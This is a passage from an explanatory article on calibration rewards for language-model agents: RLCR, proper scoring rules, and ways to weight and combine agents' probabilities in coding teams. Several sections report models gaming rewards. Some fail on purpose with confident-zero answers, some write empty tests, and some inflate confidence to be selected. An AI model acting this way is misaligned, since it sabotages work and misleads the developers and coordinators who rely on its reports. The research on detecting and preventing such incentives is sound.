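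The classic fix is to penalize wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and abstaining scores 0. If an agent has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). This is positive only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), so answering is worthwhile only above 75% with a penalty of 3, and only above 90% with a penalty of 9.

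A fixed penalty only teaches the agent to tell whether its confidence is above or below one threshold, but a coordinator deciding whether to ship a patch needs the probability itself.

### Correctness minus the Brier loss

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add that probability to the reward. They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It works as follows:

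1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. It writes an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, then states its confidence *r*, a probability that the answer is right.
3. A program checks the answer. Let *y* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model earns the correctness point minus the Brier loss:

$$y-(r-y)^2.$$

4. The model does this 32 times per question, and training makes the attempts that earned more than their group's average more likely.

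At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. At a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

Adding two goals together might have led the model to sacrifice one for the other, but Damani and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Take an answer with a probability *p* of being right. The correctness point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the best confidence is *p*, as under the Brier score alone. The expected reward for stating it is

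$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The RLCR reward can also be derived from the error penalties above. Suppose that after the agent states its confidence, an examiner draws a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1. The answer counts only if the confidence is above *t*, and then earns 2(1 − *t*) if right and −2*t* if wrong. Averaging over all thresholds gives exactly the RLCR reward. An answer that counts has a positive expected reward only when its chance of being right is above *t*, so stating that chance is the agent's best choice for every *t*. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that weighting the thresholds differently produces a family of rewards with the same two incentives.

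### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs, and answering it takes facts from two of them. They deleted one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained a second copy on 15,000 maths problems. For comparison, they trained other copies on correctness alone and asked them afterwards how confident they were.

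In the table, discrimination is the chance that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.50 for guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
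| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Maths | Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's confidences were uninformative. On HotpotQA, almost all of them were between 0.9 and 1. Confidences this high looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, because every version of the model answered about 90% of the questions correctly.

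RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the tasks it was trained on. On unfamiliar tasks it roughly halved the calibration error, but the remaining error of 0.21 to 0.25 is still too large for a coordinator to accept the agent's probabilities as stated. A developer would have to train the agent on the kind of work it will do, or correct its reports using a record of past ones.

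Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. They also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they later asked it for confidences, its error was 0.31, which fits the point about fixed thresholds.

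A stronger alternative to RLCR is a second model trained only to judge whether the first model's answers are right. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07. On maths it matched RLCR's calibration and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination of 0.78. However, it did worse on unfamiliar tasks, and it requires training and running two models.

RLCR also improved calibration in two other small models. Training on HotpotQA with RLCR instead of correctness alone cut the calibration error there from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy fell by less than a point for both. None of these experiments used a model near the size of the strongest current ones.

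### Getting answers wrong on purpose

An agent trained this way controls the event it forecasts, because it writes the answer whose correctness it predicts. Like the builder who reports 0 and then sabotages its own patch, it could report 0 and then deliberately give a wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues removed the correctness point and continued training a model that already answered well, using the Brier loss alone. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy, calibration error and Brier loss were all zero. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. A model learns to answer wrongly because it scores better when it is certain an answer is wrong than when it is unsure whether the answer is right.

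The correctness point prevents this only if it is large enough compared with the Brier term. Suppose a developer who cares a lot about calibration multiplies the Brier loss by *k*. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of

$$p-k\,p(1-p),$$

while a deliberate error reported at 0 earns exactly 0. With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.2, the honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.48 = −0.28, so the model does better by failing.

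| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, *k* = 1 | Honest attempt, *k* = 2 | Honest attempt, *k* = 3 | Deliberate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.28 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0 |

If *k* is above 1, an agent gets a higher expected score by failing on purpose whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/*k*, which is 1/2 for *k* = 2 and 2/3 for *k* = 3. RLCR uses *k* = 1, the largest value that avoids this incentive.

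With the logarithmic score, no weight on correctness is large enough to ensure that failing on purpose never scores better than trying, because the penalty for reporting a confidence near 0 on a right answer has no limit. With a weight of 1, an agent scores better on average by failing on purpose than by honestly attempting a question it has less than about a 65% chance of getting right. Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from five options and had to guess the next one. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, while the one trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34% of the time.

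On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score still answered 59.5% of the questions correctly and showed no sign of failing on purpose. Even when an exploit is possible in theory, a model may not learn it during training.

### Three conditions, and where the hacking appeared

Tan and colleagues (July 2026) worked out which rewards are safe in general. They let both payoffs depend on the stated confidence *c*, with *f*(*c*) for a right answer and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one, and set three conditions:

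1. Higher confidence earns more on a right answer and less on a wrong one.
2. Whatever the agent's chance of being right, stating that chance gives the highest expected reward.
3. An honest agent's expected reward rises with its chance of being right.

The alternatives to RLCR described above fail the third condition. A Brier loss with *k* = 3 is proper, but an agent that honestly reports a 20% chance of being right would score better by choosing an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0%.

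A developer can check a proposed reward with a little calculus. Honest reporting can only be best if *p f*′(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *g*′(*p*) = 0 for every *p*, which means that the two payoffs have to change in a fixed proportion. Tan and colleagues prove that a smooth reward meets the conditions, at least in a weak form that allows ties, exactly when

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0\ \text{ for all } c,\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0)\ge g(0).$$

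The values at 0 are limits as the confidence approaches 0. For the weighted Brier reward, both fractions equal −2*k*. A right answer stated with a confidence of 0 earns 1 − *k* and a wrong one earns 0, so the last inequality again gives *k* ≤ 1. This inequality means that a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one, even if the agent was sure it was wrong.

They looked for hacking in Qwen2.5-3B, which is less than half the size of Damani and colleagues' main model. The accuracies below are percentages, given for easy, medium and hard questions where the dataset has all three.

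| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed | HotpotQA, all hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95 / 75 / 32 | 53 / 39 / 42 | 63 / 43 / 21 | 66 |
| Brier, *k* = 1 | 95 / 75 / 31 | 51 / 38 / 40 | 63 / 42 / 20 | 65 |
| Brier, *k* = 2 | 95 / 75 / 32 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 23 / 10 | 65 |
| Logarithmic, weight 1 | 94 / 70 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 2 | 65 |

On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, both unsafe rewards led to total collapse. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, the model gave up mainly on hard questions, where theory predicts a gain from failing. With *k* = 2, it lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Late in training, it gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

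The BigMath result is harder to explain. The model got only about a third of the hard problems right, so failing on purpose should have raised its score on many of them under *k* = 2, but its accuracy didn't change. Tan and colleagues don't settle exactly when hacking appears. They warn that selective hacking can be hard to notice, because overall accuracy may still rise during training while the model gives up on some questions.

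The logarithmic score is usable if it has a small weight and the reported confidences are kept from being too extreme. With a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, the reward is safe as long as confidences stay above 1/203. The model trained with this weight was about as accurate on all four datasets as the model rewarded only for correctness.

A reward that meets the conditions can still give poor results. One of the safe rewards gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, which penalizes overconfidence severely. On DeepMath, the model trained with it solved 33% of the easy problems, compared with 53% for the model trained on correctness alone. The reward gave the model no incentive to fail, so the drop probably came from the training process.

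Safe rewards also differ in whether they push a model toward overconfidence or underconfidence. The plain Brier reward penalizes overstating a confidence by 0.1 as much as understating it by 0.1. Tan and colleagues built rewards that penalize the two errors unequally. Across three small models, the rewards that penalized overconfidence less generally produced more overconfident models, except for one model on DeepMath that often failed to format its answers properly. A developer whose coordinator does more harm by shipping bad patches than by holding back good ones could choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more.

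### Five proper scores, five different forecasters

An agent that forecasts events it can't influence can't improve its score by failing on purpose, so a proper score can be its whole reward. The August 2026 comparison by Turtel and colleagues covers this case. GPT-OSS-120B read summaries of news articles and gave the probability of events 7 to 90 days ahead in politics, economics, business, science and sport, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026. The events came from between July 2024 and January 2026, and about 28% of those in the test set happened.

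All five scores make honesty optimal, but the strength of the training signal varies with the score and the probabilities being compared. Training compares the model's sampled forecasts for the same question. Suppose two of them are 0.05 and 0.20, and the event happens. The higher forecast earns 0.26 more under the Brier score and 1.39 more under the logarithmic score. For forecasts of 0.45 and 0.60, the differences are 0.14 under the Brier score and 0.29 under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score's training signal is therefore almost five times as strong for the first pair as for the second, while the Brier score's is less than twice as strong.

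Turtel and colleagues split each model's errors into three parts. *Bias* is a tendency to report too high or too low overall. *Information* is how much the forecasts vary with the outcomes, and *noise* is variation unrelated to them. A statistical model estimates these parts, so they are less certain than the scores.

| Reward | Brier loss | Discrimination | Estimated profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.725 | |
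| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.741 | Least noise, low bias |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.751 | Much information, noise about unchanged |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.735 | Less bias, more noise than the original |
| Beta(2,8), weighted toward low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.737 | Lowest bias along with the logarithmic model |
| Beta(8,8), weighted toward 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.737 | Much information, most noise |

The logarithmic and Brier models have almost the same loss but suit different uses. The less noisy model would be better for a coordinator that asks for one forecast and acts on it. The more informative model would be better for ranking patches, or when the coordinator can average many forecasts to cancel the noise.

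It is uncertain how much of this would replicate. Turtel and colleagues trained the logarithmic and Brier versions three times each. The small differences in overall score changed from run to run, but the contrast between low noise and high information remained. The other three rewards had one run each, and the estimates for the two beta scores changed with the evaluation method. Average answer length also ranged from about 360 tokens for the spherical version to 2,700 for Beta(8,8), so the models used different amounts of computation. Three of the five authors, including the first, work at Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose software built the question set.

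### Is there a belief to report?

All of this training assumes that the model has a stable level of confidence to report. If its stated probability is unconnected to how it acts, a good average score on past questions is weak evidence of what it will do on the next one.

Yamin and colleagues compared stated probabilities with medical decisions. In their first test, described earlier, the decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the probabilities left out. Correcting the models' calibration didn't remove this discrepancy. Knowing the decision cut prediction error by 16% on average for heart disease, but by only 2% for children with fever.

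In a second test, Yamin and colleagues checked whether the probabilities guide the decisions at all. They sorted each model's reports into five groups from low to high and looked at whether its choices shifted consistently toward actions that suit a sick patient as the probability rose. The choices clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations of task and model. Another six were compatible with choices that sometimes don't change as the probability rises. Only Llama 4 Scout's choices on the fever task shifted the wrong way.

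Yamin and colleagues prove that no test of a model's reports and decisions can rule out more than these two do without assuming what the model wants. An agent that passes both behaves exactly like some roughly rational agent that believes what it reports. The strongest models came close to passing both, which is some reason to take their probabilities seriously.

The same models did less well at keeping their probabilities consistent with each other. Yamin and colleagues asked them for the chance that a patient had a condition, then for the chance of each possible value of another attribute, and for the chance of the condition given each value. The average of these conditional chances, weighted by the chance of each value, should equal the first answer. The language models' mismatch was typically much larger than that of a simple statistical model fitted to the data, and no language model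 was consistently the best.

RLCR seems to make a model's confidence more consistent on familiar tasks. Damani and colleagues had their trained model analyse the same answer several times, and its confidence usually changed little. They also added up its confidences in different answers to the same question, of which at most one could be right. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but went above 1 on unfamiliar tasks, so the model could be confident in two answers that contradicted each other. Nobody appears to have published results from Yamin and colleagues' decision tests on a model trained with RLCR.

 

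Naming the scoring rule in the prompt is much easier than training, but it has had mixed effects. In the medical experiment described earlier, announcing a squared-error grade made no clear difference for three of the four model configurations. That result is ambiguous, because a model's answers would stay the same whether it already reported its belief or ignored the rule.

Kalai and colleagues got a clearer response by stating a scoring rule that calls for different behaviour at different settings. They asked four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) 4,326 SimpleQA questions, and told each model how much credit it would get for abstaining. The models abstained more as the credit rose. But they still overestimated how often they were right, and at the settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four had negative scores and would have done better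 by never answering.

Having the model answer twice, compare its answers and abstain if they disagreed helped. Under ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer watching accuracy would reject it. When the scoring rule was stated, it improved the score for every model at every penalty.

### How well current systems forecast

Brier losses from different question sets aren't comparable, because some sets are easier than others. One fair baseline is the loss from always reporting the overall success rate, which was used earlier to judge the patch reviewers. The middle column below is calculated from the published rates.

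| Model and task | Always reporting the overall rate | Model's Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex reviewing patches | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on its own HotpotQA answers, correctness only | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| The same model trained with RLCR | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on news events, original | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| The same model trained on the Brier score | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Without calibration training, the models that judged patches or their own answers did far worse than the constant report, while the one that forecast news did slightly better. Training on a proper score left two models with real but modest skill. It brought one past the constant report by 11% of the constant's loss and widened the other's lead by 19% of that loss.

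These figures don't show how AI systems compare with good human forecasters, because Turtel and colleagues didn't put their questions to people. Models stronger than GPT-OSS-120B, which dates from 2025, may well do better too. For a comparison, people and models need to answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes, and ForecastBench is designed for this. Even a model that matched the best people on elections and ceasefires would need a separate test on patches.

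## Dividing roles and combining the agents' probabilities

A developer can train and score each agent in a team separately, but must also decide what to ask each agent, how to reward it, and how to combine the agents' probabilities into one.

### A payoff for each role

If the developer gives the tester one point for every patch that fails its tests, the tester's best policy is to write a test that no program can pass. If the builder writes the tests instead and gains from passing, it does best with tests that any program passes. A proper score doesn't help if the agent is asked to forecast the wrong event. A builder asked for the probability that its patch will pass *its own* tests can write an empty test, report a probability of 1 and get a perfect Brier score.

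Both agents control the event that determines their score. The hidden tests remove that control, as long as neither agent can see or change them. Suppose the tester gains a point for rejecting a patch that fails the hidden tests and loses a point for rejecting one that passes. If 40 of 100 patches pass, a tester that rejects all of them unread gains 60 points and loses 40. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong rejection, its total would be −60. But as with the penalties for wrong answers, the coordinator would learn only whether the tester's probability is above or below a threshold, so it is better to ask for the probability and score it with a proper scoring rule.

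Each role also needs a question that its own work helps to answer. If the tester and the reviewer both estimate the chance that a patch passes, and the tester can see the reviewer's number, the tester can copy it and earn the same score while adding nothing. The tester's work usually produces something more specific, namely a test that the patch fails. The coordinator needs to know whether that failure is real. So the tester could state the probability that a correct patch would pass the test, and the developer could score that against a known good solution. The reviewer and the builder can estimate the chance of passing the hidden tests, without seeing each other's reports. (A builder that also gains when its patch ships still has a reason to inflate its estimate.)

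### A rule from a card game

One design for teams of coding agents keeps testers useful with a rule from the card game Dixit. In Dixit, a player gives a clue to one of their cards and scores only if some of the other players, but not all of them, pick the right card. The coding version works like this:

1. At least three coders write separate programs from the same specification, without communicating.
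2. A tester, which sees only the specification, proposes a test.
3. A simple program runs the test on every coder's work. It accepts the test if at least 60% of the coders pass, but not all of them.
4. The coders learn only which tests they failed. All of them must pass every accepted test before the testers propose more.

The rule rejects impossible tests, which every coder fails, and trivial tests, which every coder passes. A tester might try to split the coders with a test that fails at random, so a coder has to pass 20 runs in a row. If a test randomly fails a third of the time, a coder has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of passing all 20.

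The rule depends on the coders making different mistakes, which is doubtful if they share a language model. If they all misread the specification in the same way, they all fail the test that would expose the mistake, so the rule rejects it as too hard. If two of three coders misread it, the rule accepts a test that requires the wrong behaviour, and the third coder has to break its correct program to pass. The design does call in a person when a coder can't catch up or every tester is stuck, which would catch some of these cases.

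Nobody has tested the design, and its thresholds are guesses. It also produces only a set of tests, so the coordinator would still have to ask for probabilities.

### Confidence means less from a critic

Instructing an agent to take a different role can change how informative its confidence is, even without changing the model. Kaddour and colleagues' bug-hunting reviewers gave better probabilities than ordinary reviewers running on the same models.

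In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) compared the two sides of a debate about grading school essays. GPT-4o-mini played both a constructor, which argued for a range of scores, and an auditor, which attacked that argument. GPT-5-mini read their texts and flagged critical failures such as invented evidence or serious contradictions. The debaters' confidence was the probability GPT-4o-mini assigned to each piece of text as it wrote it; neither debater stated a probability.

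The researchers then tested whether flagged texts tended to have lower confidence. They used AUROC, called discrimination in the tables on training, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen flagged text has lower confidence than a randomly chosen unflagged one. It was 0.804 for the constructor and 0.634 for the auditor. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a supporting argument follows a more predictable path, while a critic chooses among many possible objections.

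These two figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried many ways of summarising confidence and reported the strongest results. Both figures also come from one task and one pair of models, and an AI judge decided what counted as a failure. Still, it is risky for a coordinator to apply one confidence threshold to both roles. Correcting each role's reports using that role's own record is safer.

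### Five team structures on the same questions

Comparisons of team structures often give one team more information than another. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoided this by running every structure on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and the same 100 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The questions resolved after the model's training data ended. Agents could look up a market's price history but couldn't search the web.

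The table splits each team's Brier loss as described earlier. A low calibration term and a high discrimination term are good. The uncertainty term was 0.249 for every team.

| Structure | How it works | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Brier loss | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | A researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in sequence | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 | $0.36 |
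| Separate agents | Three agents answer alone, and a program averages them | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Planner and specialists | A planner splits the question among specialists and merges their work | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | Three agents read each other's answers and revise | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | Three agents revise until they nearly agree, for up to three rounds | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 | $0.10 |

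Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted beforehand how each structure would perform, and they count three of the five predictions as upheld, which is generous. Separate agents showed high discrimination with moderate calibration, as predicted. Consensus lost discrimination, also as predicted, but it had the worst calibration term of the five, whereas they had predicted very low calibration error around the value the agents converged on. They count debate as the third success, but only its low discrimination matched the prediction. Its calibration was no better than that of separate agents. They expected the planner to improve calibration, but its calibration was nearly the worst. They predicted that everything in the pipeline would depend on its first stage, which is hard to refute with any result.

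The differences between structures may also be due to chance. The researchers compared all ten pairs on the 94 questions that every structure had answered successfully. The smallest p-value was 0.075, above both the usual 0.05 threshold and the 0.005 threshold that corrects for ten comparisons. A resampling method separated consensus from three of the other structures at the 95% level, but not at the 99% level. If the observed gaps are real, confirming that consensus is worse would take roughly 400 to 500 questions, and separating most of the other pairs would take more than 1,000.

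No structure beat the market price, which had a loss of 0.152. The structures differed much more clearly in cost than in accuracy. The pipeline cost 3.6 times as much as three separate agents for an improvement of 0.006, so averaging separate agents is a sensible place to start.

### Does debate make agents overconfident?

Whether debate changes agents' overconfidence is unsettled, because none of the evidence here directly compares the same agents' overconfidence before and after a debate. In the comparison above, debate had the same calibration term as separate agents and a lower discrimination term. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) had pairs of small open models exchange their reasoning once, then measured how accurate the remaining answers were as the least confident ones were progressively discarded. This accuracy was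 lower after debate than for the better single agent in 7 of 10 combinations of task and confidence measure. That shows confidence was less useful after debate, but part of the decline comes from wrong answers, since debate also lowered overall accuracy on four of the five tasks.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof about identical agents that gives a reason to expect little from plain debate. In the proof, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the tally. In each round, it adds one to the tally for every answer it hears. On average, the answers it hears come in the same proportions as its tally, so debate doesn't change its expected belief in the right answer.

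If agents weight each answer by the confidence of the agent that gave it, and right answers tend to come with more confidence, the expected belief drifts toward the right answer. This requires confidence to discriminate between right and wrong answers, but not to be calibrated. If all the agents overstated their confidence by the same factor, the expected belief would still drift toward the right answer, but the coordinator would get inflated probabilities.

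Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to debate in this way. They first trained each model to state its confidence from 0 to 10, using a logarithmic score as the reward. On a set of hard questions, this cut the calibration error from 0.257 to 0.167 for Llama and from 0.217 to 0.153 for Qwen. These figures are for agents answering alone, so they don't show how debate affects calibration.

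Next, they trained the models to revise their answers after reading other agents' answers and confidences. During this stage, the models learned to skip the discussion and output only a final answer. The researchers responded by adding a bonus for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". The bonus kept the models talking, but a model could earn it without weighing anyone's argument.

The training did improve accuracy. With five agents and five rounds, untrained debate was less accurate than a majority vote in 9 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Trained debate beat the same vote in 11 of 12, by between 0.2 and 6.2 percentage points. Some of that gain could come from extra training of any kind. But models whose training included confidence also beat models trained only to pick the right answer in 11 of 12 combinations when both started from a more varied set of first answers.

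### Two agents at 0.8

Even when the agents don't debate, calibrating each one doesn't determine what probability the team should give. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) notes that work on calibration mostly concerns individual agents, even in systems with several.

Suppose half of all patches pass, and the tester and the reviewer each give a patch a 0.8 probability of passing. In odds, each says 4 to 1. If the tester ran the program and the reviewer only read the code, their evidence may be independent, given whether the patch is good. Each report then multiplies the prior odds by the strength of its evidence:

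$$\text{combined odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\frac{\text{odds}_1}{\text{prior odds}}\times\frac{\text{odds}_2}{\text{prior odds}}.$$

With prior odds of 1, the result is 16 to 1, or 0.94. But if the reviewer formed its view by reading the tester's log, the second report adds nothing and the answer stays at 0.8. Both agents can be perfectly calibrated in either case. The coordinator has to know how much their evidence overlaps, which it can't work out from the two probabilities alone.

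A report of 0.8 is also stronger evidence when the prior is lower. If only 40% of patches pass, the report raises the odds of passing from 2:3 to 4:1, a factor of six. Two independent reports of 0.8 then give odds of 24:1, or a probability of 0.96.

When two agents each give a patch a 0.8 chance of passing, averaging gives 0.8 whether or not their evidence overlaps. If their evidence is independent and the prior is 0.5, these patches pass 94% of the time, so the average is underconfident even though both agents are calibrated.

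### Discounting for overlap

Elahi and colleagues estimate the overlap from past results. Their method combines two agents that answer the same question:

1. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence. A correction curve fitted to past results makes the confidences comparable.
2. The agents read each other's reasoning and answer again.
3. Each agent keeps its first answer unless the exchange raised its confidence by more than a fitted threshold.
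4. If the two remaining answers agree, the method adds their log-odds (the logarithms of the odds). If they disagree, it picks the more confident answer and subtracts the other's log-odds.
5. It multiplies the result by a discount *w* between 0 and 1, also fitted to past results, and converts it back to a probability.

For two agents that agree, with confidences *c*₁ and *c*₂, the team's odds are

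$$\left(\frac{c_1}{1-c_1}\times\frac{c_2}{1-c_2}\right)^{w}.$$

A discount of 1 treats the evidence as independent. For two equally confident agents, a discount of 0.5 treats it as fully shared. (The formula assumes a prior of 0.5.)

The researchers tested the method on 30 pairings of models and tasks, using open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, so the agents' evidence overlapped. At the median discount, two agents at 0.8 give a team probability of 0.86. The discount cut the method's calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence came from the probabilities of the generated text, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models stated their confidence.

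To see what a wrong guess about overlap costs, suppose again that half of all patches pass and that two calibrated agents report either 0.8 or 0.2 on each. These Brier losses are calculated, not measured:

| Method | Team's probability if both say 0.8 | Loss, independent evidence | Loss, fully shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.131 | 0.160 |
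| Full sum of log-odds | 0.94 | 0.118 | 0.180 |
| Sum with a discount of 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.122 | 0.163 |

Treating shared evidence as independent makes two agents worse than one. In this example, the discounted sum is slightly worse than the best method in both columns, so it suits a coordinator that is unsure how much the agents' evidence overlaps.

However, a single discount is the same for every patch, even though the tester and the reviewer may rely on the same failing test for one patch and on unrelated evidence for the next. The discount improves calibration but not discrimination, because it leaves the ranking of answers almost unchanged. The improvement in ranking came from the earlier steps, and removing either the threshold or the addition of log-odds made the results clearly worse. Elahi and colleagues tested only two agents and one exchange. A larger team would need more fitted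 values and a longer record to fit them to.

### The claim that calibrated agents mislead the team

*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the Brier score itself gives calibrated agents an incentive to misreport their beliefs when those beliefs are positively correlated. The agents would report probabilities that are too low for events that are less likely than not. In a simulation of five agents, the team's rate of missed events rose from 2.8% with honest reporting to 20.3% with misreporting.

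This would contradict the proof that the Brier score rewards honesty, and the argument depends on two conflicting assumptions. Wang defines an agent's calibrated belief as the probability of the event given what the agent knows, but the theorem assumes that the event's true probability is the average of all the agents' beliefs.

Suppose an agent believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and expects its one colleague to believe 0.6. Under the second assumption, the agent should give the event a probability of 0.7, so 0.8 was never its calibrated belief. The two assumptions are compatible only if all agents always have identical beliefs, and in that case honest reporting is optimal. The theorem describes a group of miscalibrated agents that the Brier score pushes toward the right probability.

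The argument also doesn't explain the size of the simulated effect. The agents' reports were too low by 0.375 on average, but Wang's conjectured formula gives a shift of about 0.03 for that setting. The formula is proved only for two agents, and that proof relies on the same conflicting assumptions.

Wang also points out that classifiers trained on different but overlapping sets of features gave reports that correlated at 0.96 to 0.98. Agents that are nearly always right also nearly always agree, so high correlation doesn't by itself show that they share evidence. A coordinator should check how often the agents are wrong on the same questions.

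Wang's remedy is to reward each agent for its *marginal contribution*, the amount by which its report reduced the team's loss. This is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. It would discourage a tester from copying the reviewer, since a copied report usually adds little. Wang claims that honesty is then each agent's best policy whatever the others report, but this is false when the coordinator simply averages the reports.

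Suppose shipping a bad patch carries a loss of 7 and holding back a good one a loss of 3, so the right threshold for shipping is a 0.7 probability that the patch is good. The coordinator ships if the average report is above 0.7. The reviewer believes 0.8, and the tester, which has found nothing either way, reports the base rate of 0.5. If both report honestly, the average is 0.65, and the coordinator holds back a patch that it should ship. If the reviewer reports 0.95 instead, the average is 0.725 and the patch ships. The exaggeration cuts the team's expected loss from 2.4 to 1.4, so the payment rule rewards it. The reviewer is rewarded for doing what is best for the team, but honest reporting achieves that only if the coordinator uses honest reports well.

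Wang's simulations don't clearly favour the rule either. When agents repeatedly adjusted their reports to one another at a correlation of 0.2, they missed events 8.4 times as often as honest agents under marginal-contribution payments and 5.3 times as often under the Brier score. At a correlation of 0.5, marginal-contribution payments did better, at 8.9 times compared with 19.2 for the Brier score. Wang attributes the rule's poor results to agents that had not settled after 20 rounds.

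Marginal contribution may be more useful for deciding each agent's weight. Wang combined four conventional classifiers with four differently prompted copies of DeepSeek V4-Pro to detect network attacks. The largest weight, 0.40, went to a language model that was the second-weakest of the eight on its own, because it made different mistakes from the classifiers. Compared with a plain average, the weighted team missed fewer attacks (29.6% against 38.6%) but raised more false alarms (13.1% against 5.2%). Its accuracy was 77.3%, above the plain average's 75.3% but below the best single classifier's 78.9%.

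## When a report decides which agent is selected or approved

Besides combining probabilities, a coordinator usually uses them to choose between agents. It can't study every patch, so it gives its attention, computing time or approval to the agents that report the highest chances of success. An agent that gains from being chosen may do better by reporting a higher probability than it believes, even if its report is also graded with a proper scoring rule.

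### A fixed prize for a small lie

Under a Brier score with weight *k*, an agent that reports *d* more than it believes loses *kd*² points on average. If the higher report takes it over a cutoff, it gains the selection benefit *v*, which is the same however narrowly it clears the cutoff. Inflating the report therefore pays whenever

$$v>k\,d^2.$$

Suppose the coordinator ships every patch whose report is at least 0.9. At weight 1, the builder from the first example, which believes 0.7, gains by inflating its report to 0.9 if shipping is worth more than 0.04. A builder that believes 0.89 gains if shipping is worth more than 0.0001.

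*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no finite weight on the Brier loss prevents this, because an agent's belief can always be close enough to the cutoff for the agent to gain by lying. With a benefit of 0.04, deterring the builder that believes 0.89 would take a weight of 400. For an agent trained on its own answers, a weight above 1 also creates the incentive to fail on purpose described earlier.

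The coordinator doesn't need to publish a cutoff. If it picks the two highest reports out of six, each agent's cutoff is the second-highest report among the other five, and an agent that can guess that number knows how much to inflate. (A prize for first place distorts reports for the same reason.)

### What models did when selection paid

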